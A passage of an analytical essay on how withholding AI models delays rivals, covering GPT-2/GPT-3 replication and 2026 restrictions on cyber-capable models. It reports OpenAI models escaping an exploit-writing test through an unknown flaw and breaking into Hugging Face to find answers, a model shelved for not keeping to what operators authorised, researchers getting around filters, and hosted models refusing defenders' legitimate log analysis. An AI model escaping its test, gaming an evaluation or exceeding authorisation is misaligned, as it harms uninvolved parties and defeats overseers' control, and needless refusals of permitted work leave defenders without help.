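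Even the comparison on the ladder may overstate an open model's ability relative to its rivals. When a developer tests its rivals' public versions, safeguards may make those models refuse part of the work. The two institutes, by contrast, tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. An attacker without special access gets only the public version, so GLM-5.3 might be more useful to that attacker even if it is the weaker model.

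By the end of October, GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox's published fixes into working exploits. K3's failure in July therefore did not mean that open models would remain unable to complete the final step for long. The two results don't measure progress over those three months, though, because the models came from different developers and attacked different browsers.

### The replication of GPT-2 and GPT-3

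Two earlier models show more clearly who catches up after a developer withholds its work. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Commey describes this staged release as the standard example of a developer using time as a policy tool.

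Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, had already published their own full-size version of GPT-2 in August. They rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of computing. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which published nothing.

Withholding GPT-2 kept the public from getting a full-size model for about six months. Whether this prevented any harm is less clear. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that may be because the model was less dangerous than the company had feared.

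A public equivalent of GPT-3 took far longer to appear. In May 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper about the model, which had 175 billion parameters, but it kept the weights private and offered hosted access. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished training a larger model called Gopher seven months later. A group of volunteers called EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to build an open equivalent, but after a year and a half their largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Meta gave researchers a model of the same size as GPT-3 on request in May 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained another on a French public supercomputer and released it for anyone to download that July, almost 26 months after OpenAI's paper.

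The main difference between the two cases was cost. Training GPT-3 cost roughly 90 times as much as replicating GPT-2 had. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3-like models spread concluded that limited access to computing power had held others back most, followed by limited expertise. Costs then fell quickly. Pilz and colleagues note that two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

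The lag also depended on who was catching up. DeepMind took seven months, while anyone who wanted to download a model of that size had to wait more than two years. EleutherAI was determined and had a published method to follow, but it never caught up because it lacked enough hardware. Withholding the weights mainly held back people who, unlike DeepMind, could not train their own model.

Later lags were shorter. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, released in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model of that kind, followed four months later but did not fully catch up. So the first open model of a new type can arrive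 well before an open model that is an adequate substitute for the closed one.

### How a capability reaches others

An excluded developer can do its own research, learn from published results, steal the model, or imitate a hosted model through distillation. A restriction rarely affects all of these equally.

Restricting access has the least effect on developers who build the capability independently. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer with a capable general model, computing power and suitable exercises can do this without access to anyone else's model. The exercises are often public because researchers publish benchmarks for comparing models.

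Published results make independent work faster. The teams that replicated GPT-2 and GPT-3 had OpenAI's papers and knew the approach worked, so they could spend their money on one method. It is therefore hard to say how independent a model such as Gopher was. DeepMind trained it without OpenAI's weights, but if OpenAI had kept its results secret, DeepMind might have trained a smaller model or started later.

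Theft can cut one actor's lag to almost nothing without changing the published estimates, because a thief who copies the weights is unlikely to release them or submit them for testing. Measurements of open models are therefore weak evidence of what a hostile intelligence agency has, and such an agency may be the most important actor to keep the capability from.

How much a developer can learn by copying a hosted model depends on which questions the model will answer. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a developer that copied Fable's answers would have collected few on that subject.

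If that explanation is right, a provider can sell a general model while keeping the final step from imitators, as long as its filters work. But Kratsios's accusation is not proof, and Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking. GLM-5.3 scored much better a few weeks later, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because Z.ai achieved those scores at least partly by having the model practice. Filtering a model's answers doesn't stop another developer from training its own model through practice.

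Blocking one route to a capability delays a company less when its other routes are fast. Suppose an excluded company could get a capability through its own research at a rate of 1.5 a year and by imitation at a rate of 0.5. It would wait six months on average. If the leader stopped all imitation, the average wait would rise to eight months. If the company's own research succeeded at a rate of only 0.1 a year, stopping imitation would raise its average wait from 20 months to ten years.

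### Why a lag is not the delay a restriction causes

The delay a restriction causes is the difference between the date an outsider gets a capability under the restriction and the date it would have done so otherwise. A catch-up lag gives only the first date. If a leader finishes a model in January and keeps it private, and an excluded company matches it in July, the lag is six months.

The same measured lag can reflect different effects of the restriction, depending on what the leader would otherwise have done. If the leader would have published the weights in January, the restriction delayed the company by six months. If the leader would have published only its methods, and the company would then have finished in April, the restriction delayed it by three months. If the leader would have sold the company hosted access, the company could have used the capability from January but might not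 have built its own version until the following year. In that case, the restriction delayed the company's use of the capability but may have led it to build its own version sooner.

Private models held by leaders or followers make the measured lag misleading. Epoch AI leaves out closed models that have too few public test results, and it notes that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. If a restriction stops a leader from releasing its newest models, open models catch up with the last one it released and the measured lag shrinks, even though the real one may be growing. A follower's private models can make its lag look longer than it is. DeepMind announced Gopher a year after training it, so anyone who relied on announcements would have put its lag behind GPT-3 at about 19 months instead of seven.

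Not everyone can use an open model as soon as it is released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, 11 days later. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot did release them, under a licence that lets other organisations run the model on their own equipment. But few attackers or small organisations have the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends. The others can wait for a hosting company to offer the model, which would let that company see what they do with it, or for a smaller model to match it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within about a year.

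Commey treats getting the weights and being able to use them as separate events. In an extension of the model, an actor gains the capability when it can use the released weights or when it finds another substitute, whichever comes first. Suppose a hospital would need ten months to find the machines and staff to run K3, but could buy a comparable security service after seven. The release would then not protect the hospital any sooner. A criminal group that already rents suitable machines might need only a week to start using K3. Attackers and defenders may therefore start using the same weights many months apart, even when the developer releases them to everyone on the same day.

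## The access restrictions of 2026 and what followed

In 2026 American AI companies and the US government repeatedly cut people off from advanced models or from some of their capabilities. In four of these episodes, we can ask who lost access, how they responded and who reached the capability next. The dates rule out some explanations, because a frontier model takes months to train and test, so one that appears two weeks after a restriction can't be a response to it.

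### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but limited access to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

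All eleven named partners are American. A European bank could benefit from Microsoft's fixes to Windows, but it could not run the model on its own software unless it was among the unnamed organisations.

The excluded organisations may not have lost anything. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Before the launch, Anthropic was testing it internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders. If Anthropic would otherwise have limited the model to those testers, Glasswing gave more people access to it.

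OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI soon tested both models on its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no earlier model had completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

Anthropic's restriction cannot have caused GPT-5.5. The day after the Mythos announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and also planned to release it only to a small group of companies. So OpenAI had probably chosen its restrictions before it could see Glasswing's results.

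Sixteen days also understates how far behind OpenAI was, because Anthropic had been using its model privately before the announcement. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5 by then. With only ten attempts each, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time if the two models were equally good. But the later Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview at attacking an undefended network, but Lee and Brumley found that it was well behind at breaking into browsers.

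### How the forecasts turned out

Several people predicted in the spring how long others would take to catch up. Graham told Axios in April that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open models would match the leading ones at finding flaws in about six months. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, that many other companies would have models of the same class within six to 12 months.

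| Forecast | Period it points to | What had happened by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graham: other companies release similar models | October 2026 to October 2027 | GPT-5.5 came close on the network attack in April but was far behind on browser exploits |
| Stamos: open models match the leaders at finding flaws | About October 2026 | GLM-5.3 scored close to the leaders at causing crashes in August and was writing exploits from published fixes by the end of October |
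| Anthropic: many companies have models of this class | December 2026 to June 2027 | OpenAI's agents had written 948 Linux exploits in October; open models had some of the same skills |

If the network attack is the measure, the nearest rival caught up sooner than Graham forecast. A match in November would also have fitted Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a forecaster who relied on the trend would have made the same mistake. The trend describes how the best models improve over the years, not when a particular competitor is about to release one. Anthropic's June forecast is about many companies and can't be shown to be wrong until the middle of 2027.

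Stamos was roughly right about what open models would be able to do. His warning that every ransomware gang would then find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police is harder to confirm. The security company Sysdig said in July that it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but Lbath and colleagues' records showed no noticeable fall in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack.

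### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic reported that by 2 June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress was now limited by how quickly people could confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers and release a patch, and Anthropic said it would shift its support towards that work. It did not report how many users had installed a fix, which would show whether the head start protected anyone.

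Anthropic also planned to admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need tools this good.

Those excluded by one company have little reason to build their own model when a competitor is willing to supply a similar one. In early May, Axios reported that OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up for versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on security work. Over the same weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal, the White House was urging Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos Preview. An allied government that could not get Anthropic's model could therefore apply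 for OpenAI's, which is much quicker than building one.

The strictest stage did not last long. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May Anthropic announced plans to sell Mythos-level models to all customers, citing "swift progress" on safeguards. Five days later, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Claude Fable 5, the public version, was on sale by 12 June, about two months after Glasswing began. Competition from GPT-5.5 may have sped up the release, but Anthropic had always said it hoped to release such models widely, and it cited safeguards as the reason for the timing.

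Fable 5 came with filters that blocked or limited its work on hacking. The window closed in June for ordinary coding but stayed open for writing exploits, at least for anyone who couldn't get past the filters.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

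The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown say an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which gave them its full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix any faults, and that this turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so, and the government did not give its evidence in the letter.

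The Commerce Department based the order partly on its power to control exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using that power against every foreigner in every country. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software this way was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

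The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. The end of the order changed little for many foreign defenders. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 went back only to selected American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its other partners at home and abroad. Everyone could use Fable 5 again, but it refused most of the security work.

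An order like this can also slow the developer it applies to. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use Mythos 5 without a licence. In the earlier example with a careful developer and a careless one, this lowers the careful developer's rate, *a*, and does not change the careless one's. Two weeks would make little difference, but a permanent rule might make a lot, depending on how much of the safety work foreign employees do.

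The order affected a competitor too. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about the model's safeguards. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, then released it more widely in July. OpenAI did not gain a lead while Anthropic was shut down, because the government was restraining both companies.

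Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the middle of June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later. Both gave foreign users a capable model that the US government couldn't switch off. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order. Moonshot released K3 only five weeks after the order, so the order is very unlikely to have prompted that model either, although it may have brought both companies customers.

### Calls for sovereign AI

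The order's clearest effect was on what politicians said about *sovereign AI*, which means a country's control over the models, computers and data it depends on. Nolan (2026) collected reactions from the four days after the order in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could turn off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

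Europeans had reason to worry, because the EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. But a speech about that worry is not evidence that the restrictions led anyone to put more effort into building the capability.

The large European spending plan does not count as induced effort either, because the European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. As with Britain's plutonium reactor, the later exclusion could still have strengthened support for the plan, for example by making governments more willing to pay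 for it. The Commission had not settled who would pay, so the test of the order's influence is how much money member states commit compared with what they were offering in early June.

European institutions were also leaving American suppliers before the order. The European Parliament had replaced Google with a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft's systems. Nolan connects these moves with tariffs and American demands for Greenland. Any similar decision after June might have happened without the order.

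Mistral, the French company that is Europe's main hope for a frontier model, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Nolan's article appeared on 16 June, four days after the order, and investors rarely get that far so quickly, so the talks had probably begun before it. The order might still have improved Mistral's terms, which could be checked by comparing the final price with what investors were offering before 12 June. Whether any extra money brought Mistral closer to a frontier model would depend on whether it spent that money on training a larger model or on selling the ones it had.

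The evidence from India and Japan is also hard to interpret. In February, delegates at a summit in New Delhi were already discussing sovereign AI and a possible coalition of middle powers. At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that includes Japan and is meant to secure supplies of chips and other technology. A government can fund its own models while strengthening its ties to American suppliers, and India and Japan had begun doing both before June. New Indian or Japanese computing capacity would be evidence of a response to the order only if it exceeded what the two governments had already planned.

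Customers had good reasons to keep buying American services, whatever their politicians said. Only two of Anthropic's models were unavailable, for less than three weeks, and the next best ones still worked. Big customers also find it expensive to leave. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, for instance, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it. Even the Commission's proposals would apply a strong European standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to any supplier.

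More effort would not quickly produce a European rival either, because Europe has so little computing power. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, doubts that matching the American companies is worth the cost and would rather Europe built smaller, more efficient models. Those might be adequate for office work, but probably not for finding flaws that larger models miss.

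### The investigators who could not use the best models

Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. To find out what it had done, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the log to leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team then switched to the open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers.

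The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's own models. The company had been testing the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype to write exploits, with the usual filters off to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped from the test through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then went to Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. The attacking models were among the strongest in the world and had no filters, while the defender was using public versions that would not read the evidence. OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access to the prototype, but this restriction did nothing to prevent the attack.

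A restriction delayed a defender here, but probably not for long. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the refusals, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the rest of the response all happened within about three days. The company doesn't say how much time it lost, but it says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that using its own computers kept stolen passwords and attack data from leaving the company. That would have been a reason to choose an open model even without the refusals.

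Hugging Face was an unusually lucky victim because it keeps open models and the machines to run them as part of its business, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. If the attack had come in May, the team might have had to use the slightly weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hospital under the same attack would have had nobody who knew how to set up either model. Commey's model assigns all defenders a single substitution rate, but this case suggests that their rates may differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

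People drew much larger lessons from the episode. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to Forlini's July article. His point is fair for reading logs but not for exploits, at which even K3, a newer Chinese model than GLM-5.2, was still far behind that month. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that open models are the quickest way to give every defender what attackers already have. His company's business depends on open models, and its own report was more careful, stating that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

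Providers can narrow this kind of restriction without removing it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders within days. On 1 September, Anthropic changed its safeguards so that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions to security work in each session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The refusals in July may have contributed to this change, but developers had been complaining about refusals since Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had said in June that it would start cautiously and loosen the filters later. One of those who complained, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. This is a small sign of exclusion sending customers to substitutes, although the cause was over-cautious filters rather than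 a decision to withhold anything.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of the company's own scale for cyber capability. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some security customers got it first and most paying customers were to follow, while people on the free and cheapest plans had no access. The public version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart adds that OpenAI planned to let vetted specialists use the model for such tasks and for analysing malicious software through a programme called Daybreak.

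Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its operators had authorised. Vetting customers does not solve this problem, because the worry was what the model might do by itself, whereas the worry about its predecessor, Astra, had been what customers might do with it.

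OpenAI had already built both models, so neither decision was refraining in the strict sense. The company came closer to refraining over the summer, when it paused part of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it continued its own work on the capability with the Linux project in October.

Anthropic did not hold back a model as OpenAI had, and there is no sign that it hurried either. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* notes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out a few days before Astra, so they were not a reply to it. By mid-November Anthropic had released the next pair, which its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as a single model sold in two forms, a public one with safeguards and one for vetted users. Anthropic's successive Mythos models came about nine weeks, 12 weeks and at most 11 weeks apart. The last interval should stand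 out if OpenAI's restraint had changed Anthropic's pace, but it does not. However, three intervals are too few to detect a small change, and the last model was probably well under way before OpenAI shelved anything.

OpenAI loosened its own restriction in the meantime. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, it launched a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research within the systems that a researcher has permission to test (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Anthropic let security teams apply for advanced cyber functions on more of its models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Both companies were moving towards selling the general model to anyone but requiring customers to prove their identity and purpose before using its dangerous capabilities.

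Other models soon surpassed the restricted Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Prices also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) in April, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8, a drop of 68%. Output prices fell by the same proportion.

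Filters keep paying customers from using an ability in Opus 5.5 that exceeds that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell openly a few months before. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an outsider who wanted its ability had to obtain the model itself. With Opus 5.5, an outsider has to either get past the filters or pass the vetting with a false identity, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can make filters that are impossible to get past.

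People whom Astra refused also had an alternative in GLM-5.3. By the end of October it could write exploits from published fixes, which public Astra won't do. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 before Astra's release, so OpenAI's restriction did not cause Z.ai to develop it. But GLM-5.3 made the restriction less useful against attackers who were content to exploit flaws that others had already found and fixed.

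### Records that could separate cause from coincidence

In each episode, those excluded turned to a model that was finished or nearly finished when the restriction began. This is only weak evidence against induced effort, because so little time had passed. If a new frontier model takes a year from first budget to release, nobody could have released one in response to the April restriction before April 2027. Fine-tuning an open model is much faster, but a criminal group that had done so would not announce it.

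The episodes also overlap. By August a German company might have missed out on Mythos Preview, lost Fable 5 for 19 days and had its security questions refused by two providers. If it then started paying for its own model, no one could tell which of these events had caused the decision, or whether falling prices would have led to it anyway. As with nuclear sanctions, nobody can count those who gave up.

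Some of the missing evidence probably exists in company files. The most useful would be the dates on which developers approved budgets, ordered chips and began training runs, because a run that began in May cannot be a response to an order in June. The next most useful would be the applications to the vetted programmes, with the date of each decision and what the rejected applicants used instead. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access in April and planned to add some 150 more from June, so a researcher could compare how fast the two groups fixed similar flaws while only the first group had access. The comparison would have to account for how the groups were chosen, since Anthropic presumably picked the most important and best-prepared organisations first. Investigators could also record when a hosted model refuses them and when they get the work done another way, which would measure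 the delay that Hugging Face did not.

The June order allows an unusually good comparison because Anthropic cut off American customers as well. Both groups suffered the same outage, but only foreign customers had reason to think the US government had aimed it at them. Suppose that over the next six months 8% of Fable's German customers moved some work to a European or open model, and 5% of similar American customers did. The outage and ordinary changes of supplier could account for the 5%, leaving three percentage points to be explained by fear of losing access again. If the German rate had already been two points higher than the American rate over a six-month period before June, only one point would be left. Anthropic and the companies that resell its models could do this calculation from their billing records.
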